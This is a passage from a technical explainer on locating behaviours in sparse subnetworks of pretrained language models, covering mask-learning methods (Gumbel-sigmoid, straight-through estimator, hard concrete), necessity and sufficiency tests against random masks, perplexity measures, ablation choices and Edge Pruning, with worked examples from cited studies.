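# Finding sparse subnetworks in pretrained language models and testing them against random masks

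## What does it mean to locate a behaviour in a sparse subnetwork?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and even a small model has more than a hundred million of them. Locating a behaviour in a sparse subnetwork means selecting a small share of those weights, or of the connections between the model's parts, and showing by experiment that the behaviour depends on the selection. The behaviours are usually narrow, such as completing "A house is a" with "building" or choosing the right name at the end of a sentence about two people. Researchers do this partly to understand how the model produces such completions, since nobody wrote the mechanism by hand. There is also a practical reason. If one fact depends on a small set of weights, an engineer might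 be able to remove that fact and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

In the basic experiment, a search procedure selects elements of a trained model. Researchers then switch off either the selected elements or all the others, and measure how the model's performance changes. They repeat the measurement with a random selection of the same size, because switching off almost any part of a network does some harm.

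### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Work on their internals mostly follows the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum that passes through the whole model. A series of blocks then adds to the sum, and each block contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. For example, to predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the model has to move information about her name to the end of the sentence. The MLP layer works on each position separately and passes the vector through thousands of simple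 units called neurons. After the last block, the model converts the sum into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Heads and MLP layers take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. If y₀ is the starting vector and yⱼ the output of part j, then in a simple chain of parts, part i computes

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁).

Every earlier part therefore connects directly to every later one, even across many blocks, and an experimenter can cut a single connection, called an edge, by changing one term of one sum. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) counts 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights. A circuit is a sparse subgraph of these parts and edges that researchers propose as the mechanism for one task.

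### Masks, and the units they select

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each element that the search could select. If θ is the model's weights and m is the mask, their elementwise product, m ⊙ θ, keeps the weights with a 1 and sets the others to zero. For example, if a toy model has the weights (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.8) and the mask is (0, 1, 0, 0), the subnetwork is (0, −1.2, 0, 0). The opposite mask, 1 − m, gives the remaining model, (0.5, 0, 0.3, 0.8). The search changes only m, and the weights stay frozen. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, explain that the final entries should be strictly 0 or 1 because values in between could rescale the weights, and the search might then alter the function it was supposed to find.

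The elements of a mask can vary widely in size. A weight mask acts on individual weights. A neuron mask switches all the weights attached to a neuron on or off together. An edge mask acts on the connections between heads and MLP layers and leaves the weights inside those parts unchanged. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) tried a range of sizes on BERT, an early transformer for text classification and similar tasks. Depending on the run, each entry of their mask covered a single weight, the 768 weights of a neuron or, at the coarsest setting, an entire 768-by-768 matrix. Masks that mix element types are common. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), the mask multiplies the output of each attention head and the activation of each MLP neuron by 0 or 1.

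The choice of unit determines how many candidates a search must consider. The models that Li and Subramani (2026) studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. A weight mask has tens of millions of entries or more. The unit also limits which behaviours a search can separate. Neurons often take part in several unrelated behaviours, so removing one can disturb all of them. Csordás's group similarly points out that two functions can pass through the same neuron but use different weights to compute their results. Selecting individual weights can separate behaviours more finely, but Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, warn that the selection may be noisy, since many weights are redundant and a search over so many can overfit.

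### Where the idea came from

Masks began as a tool for compression. Researchers have pruned weights from trained networks since about 1990, and later methods cut more than 90% of them without loss of accuracy. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin trained small image classifiers, pruned the weights of smallest magnitude, reset the remaining weights to their values from before training, and trained again. The resulting subnetworks, often 10–20% of the full network or less, matched its accuracy, while randomly sampled subnetworks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin called the successful subnetworks winning tickets. It now looks doubtful that a pretrained language model has only one such ticket, at least for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), nearly all of 20 random selections of 1% of the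 weights were enough for this kind of fine-tuning, and the selections barely overlapped. Researchers began applying masks to frozen language models around 2020. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Zhao, Lin and colleagues adapted BERT and related models to eleven tasks by choosing which weights to keep, with results comparable to ordinary fine-tuning. Csordás's group and then Cao, Sanh and Rush used the same technique to find out what a trained network already contained. Research on circuits developed separately. It began with vision models, Elhage and colleagues extended it to transformers, and others then automated the search for circuits, which had taken a great deal of manual work. Edge masks combined learned masks with the study of circuits.

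### Removing the subnetwork and keeping only the subnetwork

Once a search has produced a mask, researchers can test the subnetwork in two ways. They can remove it and check whether the behaviour gets worse, which tests whether the subnetwork is necessary. Or they can keep only the subnetwork, switch off everything else, and check whether the behaviour survives, which tests whether it is sufficient.

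Csordás's group ran both tests on a small recurrent network that had learned to compute a + b and c + d modulo 100. They learned a mask that selected weights for a + b. With only those weights kept, accuracy was 100% on a + b and 1% on c + d, which is chance. With those weights removed, accuracy was 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d. The network had evidently learned addition twice, in separate sets of weights. The separation was less clear in a feedforward network. Keeping only the selected weights again gave 100% accuracy on a + b, but removing them left accuracy on a + b at 20% on average, with wide variation between runs, and lowered accuracy on c + d by a few points.

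A subnetwork can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it, and vice versa. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism, either copy is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the model can use the other if one is removed. An MLP layer near the input may be necessary for processing almost any sentence and yet produce nothing useful by itself. So when removing a subnetwork damages a behaviour, the subnetwork may still contain only part of the mechanism, and when a subnetwork performs well in isolation, the full model may still not rely on it.

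Another weakness of sufficiency tests is that choosing a mask can itself be a way of learning a task. A pretrained model's score is therefore informative only when compared with the score from a random network. Cao's team made this comparison by running their search on a copy of BERT with randomly reset layers. The search still found subnetworks that tagged parts of speech with 87.5% accuracy, against 93.4% for the pretrained model. This was partly expected, because the word embeddings stayed intact and a word's part of speech can often be guessed without context. The gap was far wider for dependency parsing, which needs more context: the random network scored 54.3 and the pretrained model 86.9.

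*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) distinguishes strict necessity from partial necessity. A circuit is strictly necessary if the performance of the model that remains after the circuit is removed has no statistical relation to the original model's performance. It is partially necessary if removing it usually does more harm than removing a random circuit. A comparison with random masks can support only partial necessity.

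Neither experiment rules out a subnetwork that matters for everything the model does. A third requirement is therefore specificity, which means that removing the subnetwork should damage the target behaviour and leave others alone. Testing this takes two sets of examples, a target set on which performance should fall and a control set on which it should hold. Bayazit's team, for instance, want removal to suppress a chosen group of facts while the model keeps its other facts and its general ability to predict text. Circuits do not always meet this requirement. Li and Subramani found that removing one task's circuit of heads and MLP layers typically hurt an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific.

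### What "99% sparse" counts

Sparsity is the share of maskable elements that lie outside the subnetwork. At 98.6% sparsity, the subnetwork holds 1.4% of them. The percentage alone does not reveal which experiment the researchers ran, and usage varies:

| Work | Figure | What it counts | What the researchers run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayazit and colleagues | 98.6% | weights outside the subnetwork | the model without the subnetwork |
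| Bhaskar and colleagues | over 99.96% | edges outside the circuit | the circuit alone |
| Zhao and colleagues | 5% | zeros in the mask at the start of the search | the weights that the final mask keeps |
| Frankle and Carbin | 25%, in an example | weights that survive pruning | the surviving weights, after retraining |

The figures in the top two rows look alike but describe nearly opposite conditions. The model in the removal experiment keeps almost all its weights, while only 0.04% of the edges in the circuit experiment carry the original signal. Frankle and Carbin use "sparsity" to mean the share of weights kept rather than removed, so a network that has lost three quarters of its weights has a sparsity of 25%.

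A sparsity percentage also depends on which weights are counted. Bayazit's team masked only the large weight matrices in the upper half of the model. In GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, those matrices hold roughly 42 million weights, so a subnetwork at 98.6% sparsity keeps about 600,000 weights, or half a percent of the model.

### Measuring the damage with perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct tokens. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

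PPL = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N).

Lower perplexity is better. For a single token, perplexity is 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose a model gives "building" a probability of 0.02 after "A house is a". Its perplexity on that token is 50, the same as if it gave 50 tokens equal probability. If removing a subnetwork cuts the probability to 0.004, perplexity rises to 250. The change, ΔPPL, is the remaining model's perplexity minus the original model's on the same text, which here is +200.

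ΔPPL depends on the starting perplexity. When a token's probability falls fivefold from 0.5 to 0.1, its perplexity rises from 2 to 10, a ΔPPL of 8. The same fivefold fall from a lower starting probability gives a larger ΔPPL. A large ΔPPL on obscure facts and a small one on easy text can therefore reflect the same proportional damage, so it helps to report the original perplexity alongside the change. ΔPPL also depends on which tokens are averaged. Bayazit et al. score a fact only on its final word, but score ordinary text on every token.

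Studies of circuits often use other measures, such as the difference between the model's scores for a right and a wrong answer ("Mary" and "John" in the sentence about the apple) or the distance between the output distributions of the circuit and the full model. Both can measure faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit run on its own reproduces the full model's output on the task.

### What takes the place of a removed part

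Ablation means switching off part of a model to see what changes. With a weight mask, this normally means setting weights to zero. Ablating a head, neuron or edge involves more choice, because something must replace the values it passes to later parts of the model. Zero ablation replaces them with zeros. A common alternative is to use the activations that the same part produces on a corrupted input, a slightly altered text that calls for a different answer.

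Shi's team illustrate the procedure with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". A sensible continuation is a number above 73. For the corrupted input, they change 1973 to 1901, which keeps the sentence intact but removes the restriction. They run the model on the corrupted text and store its activations. Then they run it on the original text and insert a stored activation wherever the circuit lacks an edge, so that information about the 73 can reach the output only through the circuit.

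The choice of replacement for activations outside the circuit changes what the circuit has to do. Under zero ablation, an isolated circuit must supply everything, including the grammar and the expectation that two digits come next. Corrupted activations already supply the grammar and that expectation, so the circuit has to supply only the restriction to later years. The same circuit could easily fail under zero ablation and pass with corrupted activations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that zero is an arbitrary value and can push a model far from its usual range of activations. They also describe replacement by random noise and by the average activation over a dataset. Seven earlier studies in their survey used seven different combinations of such choices, and Miller and colleagues found that apparently minor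 choices can shift faithfulness scores considerably.

Corrupted inputs also allow the opposite test, in which the experimenter runs the model on the corrupted text, inserts the original activations for the selected part, and checks whether the right answer comes back. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this denoising and uses it to show which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a run on the original text to show which ones are necessary. Miller's team note that denoising isolates a circuit less strictly than corrupting everything outside it, because the restored signal can travel onward through edges outside the circuit.

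### A complete claim needs a control

A full localisation claim specifies the part of the network, the behaviour and the control. Saying only that a fact is stored in 1% of the weights is too vague to test. A removal experiment could instead test the claim that setting 600,000 specific weights of GPT-2 small to zero raises perplexity on a particular set of facts by a stated amount, while leaving perplexity on other facts and on ordinary text nearly unchanged. The claim would also require that setting an equal number of randomly selected weights to zero does far less damage to the target facts.

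Researchers compare a subnetwork with random masks because few weights in a trained network do nothing. When Bayazit's team removed random subnetworks at 98.6% sparsity from GPT-2 small, average perplexity on their target facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, rose by 24.3 from 162.4. It also rose by 14.6 from 73.2 on other facts and by 2.2 from 37.7 on ordinary text. A researcher who measured only the target facts could have mistaken the 15% rise for evidence that the removed weights encoded those facts.

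Li and Subramani define necessity as the accuracy after removing a random set of the same size as the circuit, minus the accuracy after removing the circuit, divided by the original accuracy. If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without a random set and 30% without the circuit, necessity is (70 − 30) / 80 = 0.5, so the ten points lost to random removal are not attributed to the circuit. Their random sets also contain the same mix of heads and MLP layers as the circuit, because a set made mostly of heads would be a poor comparison for a circuit made mostly of MLP layers, even if the two were the same size.

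## How is a mask over individual weights learned?

A model with n maskable weights has 2ⁿ possible masks, and the upper half of GPT-2 small has about 42 million maskable weights. That is too many masks to try, so researchers search with gradient descent, which is also used to train the network itself. Gradient descent reduces a loss, a number that gets lower as the model gets closer to the desired behaviour. For every adjustable number, it computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that number changed slightly, and then moves the number a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

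Gradient descent can't directly learn a mask of zeros and ones because the gradient gives it no direction in which to move. Suppose each weight has an adjustable number l, and the mask selects the weight when l is above 0. Moving l from −0.20 to −0.19 leaves the mask entry at 0, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), which searches trained networks for subnetworks that rely less on a bias in the data, explains that the derivative of a step function is zero everywhere except at the step, where it is undefined.

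Mask values between 0 and 1 would restore the gradient, but they would also rescale weights, and rounding them at the end could produce a different model from the one the search optimised. The usual solution is to run the model with mask values of exactly 0 or 1 and compute the gradient using the continuous scores that determine them.

### From a logit to a zero or a one

Bayazit and colleagues took their procedure from Csordás and colleagues. Each weight i has a logit lᵢ, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the logit into a probability. At each training step the search draws two random numbers, U₁ and U₂, uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes a score:

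sᵢ = σ((lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ).

The score follows the concrete distribution, also known as the Gumbel-sigmoid because the noise is the difference between two draws from a Gumbel distribution. At a low temperature τ, most scores lie close to 0 or 1. If the score is above 0.5, the mask entry is 1 and the weight belongs to the subnetwork. Otherwise the entry is 0.

For example, suppose a weight has a logit of −0.2, the temperature is 1, and the draws are U₁ = 0.3 and U₂ = 0.6. The logarithms of the draws are −1.204 and −0.511. Their ratio is 2.357, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.857. The score is σ(−0.2 − 0.857) = σ(−1.057), or about 0.26, so the mask entry is 0. Swapping the two draws changes the sign of the noise, so the score becomes σ(−0.2 + 0.857) = σ(0.657), or about 0.66, and the entry is 1.

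The same logit can thus give either result, and Csordás and colleagues prove that the score exceeds 0.5 with probability σ(lᵢ). The score exceeds 0.5 exactly when lᵢ is greater than log(log U₁ / log U₂), which rearranges to U₁ > U₂ᵏ with k = e^lᵢ. For a fixed U₂, this has probability 1 − U₂ᵏ. Averaging over all values of U₂ gives 1 − 1/(k + 1), which equals σ(lᵢ). A weight with a logit of −0.2 therefore enters the subnetwork in 45% of draws, whatever the temperature. Because the draws for different weights are independent, each step tests a new combination of weights, and weights with higher logits appear in more of them.

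### The straight-through estimator

The threshold at 0.5 is still a step function, so the noise alone does not solve the problem of the zero gradient. The search gets around it by writing the mask entry as

mᵢ = [1(sᵢ > 0.5) − sᵢ]_detach + sᵢ,

where 1(sᵢ > 0.5) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. "Detach" instructs the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. In the example, the first pair of draws gives (0 − 0.26) + 0.26 = 0 and the swapped pair gives (1 − 0.66) + 0.66 = 1, so the model runs with a strict zero or one. In the gradient calculation only the final sᵢ counts, and its derivative with respect to the logit is sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)/τ. That is 0.19 for the first pair and 0.22 for the second. This device is called the straight-through estimator, because the gradient passes through the threshold as if the threshold were not there.

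Suppose that, with the first pair of draws, the loss falls at a rate of 0.5 as mᵢ rises, so removing the weight would help. The gradient for the logit is −0.5 × 0.19, or about −0.096. With a step size of 0.2, gradient descent raises the logit from −0.2 to −0.181 and the probability of selection from 45.0% to 45.5%. Real searches use the Adam optimiser or a close variant, which rescales each step, so the exact change differs. Over tens of thousands of steps, these small changes separate the weights worth removing from the rest.

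The estimator is approximate because it uses the effect of a very small change in mᵢ to determine whether mᵢ should jump from 0 to 1, while thousands of other entries also change between steps. Csordás and colleagues point out that the errors do not build up from layer to layer, since each gradient path contains at most one such threshold. To obtain the final mask, they drop the noise and select every weight with σ(lᵢ) above 0.5. This changes little because they found that the probabilities mostly end up near 0 or 1.

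Some searches fix the size of the subnetwork in advance. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets the mask to 1 for the k attention heads with the highest scores and to 0 for all others, and the gradient again passes through the continuous scores. The temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.1 during training, which sharpens the scores. Fixing k removes the need to tune a penalty on size, but the researcher has to decide beforehand how many elements the behaviour requires.

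### What the first weight masks were for

Zhao and colleagues used masks in 2020 to save memory. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a complete copy of the model for every task, with 32 bits per weight, whereas a mask needs one bit per weight, or about 3% as much. Their search compared a real number for each weight with a fixed threshold, without random noise, and used the straight-through estimator for the gradient. Masking did not always match fine-tuning. On a small dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, masked BERT scored 69.5% and fine-tuned BERT 69.2%. With RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, masking scored 69.2% and fine-tuning 78.2%.

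Cao and colleagues used masks as probes, or tests of what a network already represents. The standard probe is a small new network trained on the model's internal vectors, and it may learn the task by itself. Cao's method instead removes weights until what remains performs the task, although it still trains a simple output layer. On dependency parsing, which identifies the grammatical links between words, a standard probe scored about ten points lower than the mask, but the two scored about the same on a BERT with randomly reset layers. Subnetworks for parts of speech lay in lower layers than those for parsing, and those for recognising names lay higher still. In the reset model, the subnetworks were spread evenly across the layers. Cao's method uses hard concrete, a version of the concrete distribution that stretches the scores and clips them so that exact zeros and ones occur without a threshold.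 *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses it.

Csordás and colleagues asked whether networks use separate weights for separate functions. In image classifiers, they learned one mask on data from all ten classes and another on data from only nine. With the second mask, the network lost much of its accuracy on the omitted class and little on the others, so some weights were used only for that class. They kept finding that networks share few weights between tasks, which could have been a fault of their method, so they ran a check that few later studies have repeated. They edited a network by hand so that its hidden layers could be used equally well for either of two additions, and their method correctly detected almost complete sharing in those layers.

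Masks can also reverse edits to a model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues trained a single mask over weights edited by ROME and MEMIT, two methods that change a fact in a model by modifying MLP weights. The mask reversed 80% of the edits in the training set and over 70% of those in the test set.

### An objective for removal

The early searches asked which weights to keep for a task. Bayazit and colleagues ask which weights to remove, so their search computes its main losses on the remaining model. The loss has four terms, and three of them use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a distribution Q is from a reference distribution P:

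KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

The suppression term is KL(U ‖ remaining model) on the target set, where U is the uniform distribution over tokens. For "A house is a building", this term is lowest when the remaining model gives every token the same probability of being the last word.

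The first maintenance term is KL(original model ‖ remaining model) on control facts, which are written in the same kind of sentence as the target facts. It prevents the search from suppressing the target facts by destroying the model's ability to handle all sentences of that form. The second maintenance term is the same divergence on Wikipedia text, and it prevents damage to the model's general language ability. Both terms hold the remaining model to the original model's predictions, including the wrong ones, without using the correct answers.

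Suppression and maintenance can conflict, as an example with a four-token vocabulary shows. If the original model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on a target fact, the suppression loss is 0.43, and it falls to 0 if the remaining model gives each token 0.25. But if the same flattening happens on a control fact, the maintenance loss rises from 0 to 0.45. The search can lower the total loss only by finding weights that affect the target prediction but not the control prediction.

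The sparsity term is the average of σ(lᵢ) over all maskable weights. Many weights hardly affect the other three terms, and without a penalty they would remain in the subnetwork by default. The complete objective is

L = λ₁ L_suppress + λ₂ L_control facts + λ₃ L_text + λ₄ L_sparsity,

where each λ sets the importance of one term.

The uniform distribution is an extreme target, and training toward it may remove more than the fact. Someone who had forgotten what a house is would still complete the sentence with a noun, but a model with a uniform prediction would be just as likely to continue with a comma. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* uses a milder target for multiple-choice questions. It lowers the probability of the right answer to chance level and raises that of the wrong answers, so the model still performs the task but answers incorrectly. It also adds a sufficiency term, which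 requires the selected parts to restore the answer when the subject's name is missing from the prompt.

*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes DiscoGP, a method that learns masks over weights and edges together using another combination of loss terms. One term makes the subnetwork reproduce the original model's outputs, another makes the rest of the model perform poorly, and a third keeps the subnetwork small. The method has no term for preserving unrelated behaviours.

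### Dropping one term at a time

Bayazit and colleagues tested their objective by leaving out one term and repeating the search on GPT-2 small. The figures are averages over three target sets and two seeds:

| Objective | Sparsity | ΔPPL, target facts | ΔPPL, control facts | ΔPPL, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 98.6% | +378 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Without suppression | 99.5% | −7.2 | −3.2 | +0.2 |
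| Without maintenance on control facts | 99.8% | +21,141 | +1,698 | +0.2 |
| Without maintenance on text | 99.2% | +260 | +9.0 | +25.9 |

Without the term for control facts, perplexity on the target facts rises by 21,141, more than fifty times as much as with it, and perplexity on the control facts rises by 1,698. A uniform prediction over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a perplexity of 50,257, so the remaining model can barely predict how the target sentences end. The subnetwork holds only about 84,000 weights (99.8% sparsity), compared with 600,000 for the full objective. Disabling a whole type of sentence evidently takes fewer weights than disabling a dozen examples of it. Perplexity on ordinary text barely changes, so a researcher who used only Wikipedia as a control would have mistaken this subnetwork for an excellent result.

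Removing the text term worsens predictions on ordinary text by 25.9 and does not help with suppression, which ranged from −1.5 to +402. Without the suppression term, the search only improves predictions on facts in general, including the target facts. Bayazit's team did not test removing the sparsity term, because without it the search stays at its initial sparsity.

Training the subnetwork to express the target facts by itself, with no other requirement on its behaviour, gave 99.8% sparsity. Removing this subnetwork raised perplexity by 154 on the target facts, but also by 83.5 on the control facts. The weights that suffice to produce the target facts apparently include some that the model needs for facts of any kind. Adding the expression requirement to the four-part objective protected the control facts, but made the subnetwork three times as large as with the four-part objective alone,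 at 4.3% of the maskable weights.

### Settings that shape the result

Some of what a search finds depends on decisions made before it starts. Bayazit and colleagues restrict the search to the upper half of the model because earlier research suggested that the lower layers process basic features of language on which factual recall depends. They compared four ranges in GPT-2 small, which has twelve blocks, using four target sets and two seeds. The weight counts below follow from the size of the model:

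| Blocks open to the search | Sparsity | Approximate weights selected | ΔPPL, target facts | ΔPPL, control facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 95.6% | 3.7 million | +243 | +11.8 |
| Top 9 | 97.3% | 1.7 million | +670 | −1.4 |
| Top 6 | 98.6% | 600,000 | +870 | +0.4 |
| Top 3 | 99.2% | 170,000 | +1,185 | +4.2 |

The search did worst when it could mask weights anywhere in the model, even though the full model contains every subnetwork that the narrower ranges allow. Gradient descent failed to find the better solutions, so a learned mask should be read as one workable answer rather than the best possible one. These subnetworks lie in the upper half of the model because the search was restricted to it, so their location isn't evidence of where facts are stored. Zhao and colleagues also found that masking from the top down usually worked better than masking from the bottom up, but on a test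 of grammatical acceptability, results improved as they allowed masking in more layers.

The initial logits matter too. Csordás and colleagues start with a 90% probability of keeping each weight, so that the network can still do its task while the search removes unneeded weights. Zhao and colleagues got reasonable results when the first mask removed 3–10% of the weights, and poor ones when it removed 95%. Bayazit and colleagues start at a 45% probability of selection, the logit of −0.2 in the worked example, and describe this as starting with an empty subnetwork. The mask without noise is empty, since 0.45 is below the threshold, but the masks sampled at the first step select 45% of the weights. The first remaining model therefore lacks almost half of the weights in the large matrices of its upper layers.

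In a comparison of four starting probabilities, target perplexity rose by an average of 332 when the start was 0.25, 1,288 at 0.45, 939 at 0.50 and 13,043 at 0.75. The rises at 0.75 ranged from 4.6 to 26,082. Each average is exactly halfway between its minimum and maximum, as it would be if it came from only two values, so the comparison is weak evidence for ranking the settings.

The loss weights control the trade-off between the search's aims. Average target ΔPPL was 12,516 when Bayazit's team tripled the weight on suppression and set the others to 1, but only 17 when they tripled the weight on ordinary text instead. Their main experiments use 1.5 for suppression and 1 for each maintenance term, while the sparsity weight starts at 2 and rises to 3 in the second half of training. Csordás and colleagues set the penalty on size more systematically. They learn a mask for everything the network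 can do, strengthen the penalty until performance drops, and then relax it until the network recovers, for example to 95% of its original accuracy. They search for a mask for part of the network's abilities only after setting the penalty this way.

### Weights or neurons

The same procedure can learn a neuron mask if all the weights attached to a neuron share one logit. In Bayazit's version, each mask entry covers the weights in one matrix that connect to the same input neuron. For the upper half of GPT-2 small, this grouping leaves roughly 32,000 choices instead of 42 million.

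A mask with fewer entries has less capacity to learn something new itself. Cao and colleagues measure this capacity in bits, one per mask entry. A weight mask over BERT takes 42 million bits, a neuron mask about 55,000, and a mask over entire matrices 72. Even with 72 bits, the method tagged parts of speech and parsed sentences with high accuracy. A mask that small can hardly contain a grammar of English, so the knowledge was probably already in BERT, although the trained output layer may have helped. This reasoning doesn't apply to a weight mask, because 42 million binary choices leave ample room to fit a small target set by chance. The sets from WordNet contain between 11 and 19 facts, and some combination of choices could happen to disrupt exactly those sentences.

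However, neurons separate behaviours less finely than weights do. In the main experiment by Bayazit and colleagues, removing neurons suppressed the WordNet target facts somewhat more than removing individual weights did, but it also raised perplexity on control facts by 22.2, while the weight masks left it practically unchanged. The neuron masks covered 4.7% of the maskable weights, compared with 1.4% for the weight masks. Bayazit and colleagues suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. None of the weight-mask subnetworks they examined contained all the weights of any one neuron, so a search over neurons could not have found them.

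*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* found more selective masks over neurons and attention heads in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. These masks affected single facts and left others largely intact. They may be more selective because the larger models have many more neurons to choose from, or because the objective was different.

### Choosing the checkpoint

A search produces a series of masks, since the logits change at every step. Bayazit and colleagues train for 40,000 steps on GPT-2 small and save checkpoints along the way. They then look for a checkpoint that meets a set of thresholds, and try a looser set if none does:

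| Attempt | Minimum ΔPPL, target facts | Maximum ΔPPL, control facts | Maximum ΔPPL, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 40 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 50 | 15 | 4 |

If no checkpoint passes even the fourth set, they take the last checkpoint. In the trial of different loss weights, the average number of checkpoints that passed per weight-mask search ranged from 2.5 to 145, and no neuron masks passed.

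Some such rule is necessary because the four aims conflict and the final step may not be the best compromise. But the rule selects on ΔPPL, which is also used later to compare the learned mask with a random one. The learned mask is therefore chosen from many checkpoints, while the random mask is drawn only once. Suppose the search does not work at all, so each checkpoint has the same 10% chance of passing as a random mask. At least one of 100 independent checkpoints would still almost certainly pass. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real advantage is smaller, but it always favours the learned mask.

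Random masks can pass some of these thresholds. Bayazit's team report random masks from three seeds for a target set about locations. The largest rise in target perplexity was 55.8, and none of the three masks raised perplexity by more than 4.6 on control facts or 1.9 on ordinary text, so at least one met the second set of thresholds. Selection cannot explain the whole difference here, because the learned masks for the same facts raised target perplexity by at least 469. Selection matters more for target sets on which the learned mask has a modest effect.

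One fair comparison would draw as many random masks as there are checkpoints and choose among them by the same thresholds. Another would choose the checkpoint on one set of examples and measure ΔPPL on a different set. Control facts and ordinary text are plentiful enough to split this way. A dozen target facts are too few, but researchers can hold out some phrasings of each fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, for example, trains each mask on five phrasings and tests it on two others.

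## How is a mask over the connections between components found?

An edge mask selects connections between attention heads and MLP layers. Each edge runs from a writer, the part that produces an output, to a reader, a later part that includes this output in its input sum. A head uses its input to compute a query, a key and a value. The query and key determine which positions the head takes information from, and the value determines what information it moves. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) treats the three as separate readers, as does most later work.

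GPT-2 small has 12 blocks with 12 heads each. If the blocks are numbered from 0, each of the 36 query, key and value inputs to the heads in block i receives 13i + 1 earlier outputs, which are the token embeddings and the outputs of 12 heads and one MLP layer from every earlier block. The MLP layer also receives the outputs of the 12 heads in its own block. These connections total 32,334 edges across all blocks. The final prediction uses all 157 outputs, which brings the total to 32,491. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports the same number. A search over edges therefore has far fewer choices than a search over 42 million weights.

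### What a removed edge carries

When a search cuts an edge, most methods replace the writer's output with its output on a corrupted input. For "The keys on the cabinet", the corrupted text might be "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is" instead of "are". With mask entry mⱼᵢ for the edge from part j to part i, part i computes

yᵢ = fᵢ( Σⱼ [ mⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − mⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ ] ),

where ỹⱼ is the stored output of part j on the corrupted text. If every entry is 1, this is the ordinary run on the original text, and if every entry is 0, it is the run on the corrupted text. The model recomputes yⱼ during the run with the mask, so a writer inside the circuit may itself be working from mostly corrupted inputs.

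Bhaskar and colleagues prefer corrupted activations to zeros because the sums stay close to their normal range and each cut tests one difference between two texts, in this case whether the subject is singular or plural. But when Conmy and colleagues tested their search on two small transformers compiled from known programs, it did poorly with corrupted activations and recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

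### Learning the mask with Edge Pruning

Conmy and colleagues adapted the mask search of Cao, Sanh and Rush to select whole attention heads and MLP layers, but this version generally recovered known circuits less well than their own step-by-step search. Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, instead learns a mask entry for each edge between components.

An edge mask requires a change to how the model runs, because two components that read from the same point in the residual stream may need different sums of earlier outputs. Edge Pruning therefore keeps a list of all earlier outputs, called a disentangled residual stream, and computes a separate sum for each component. The list takes more memory than a running sum, but the full model's weights and function stay the same.

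During the search, mask entries can take values between 0 and 1. With an entry of 0.7, the receiving component gets 70% of the original output and 30% of the corrupted one. Gradient descent therefore works without the straight-through estimator, but the search may produce a mask that depends on partial edges, which the final circuit cannot contain.

To push the entries toward 0 and 1, Edge Pruning draws them from the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (2017). Each edge has one learnable number, log α. At every step the search draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

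s = σ( ⅔ log(u / (1 − u)) + log α ),

m = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

The second line stretches the range of s from (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1) and then clips the result to [0, 1]. Suppose log α is 2. If u = 0.3, then s = σ(−0.565 + 2) = 0.808 and m = 0.87. If u = 0.7, then s = 0.929, which stretches to 1.014 and is clipped to m = 1.

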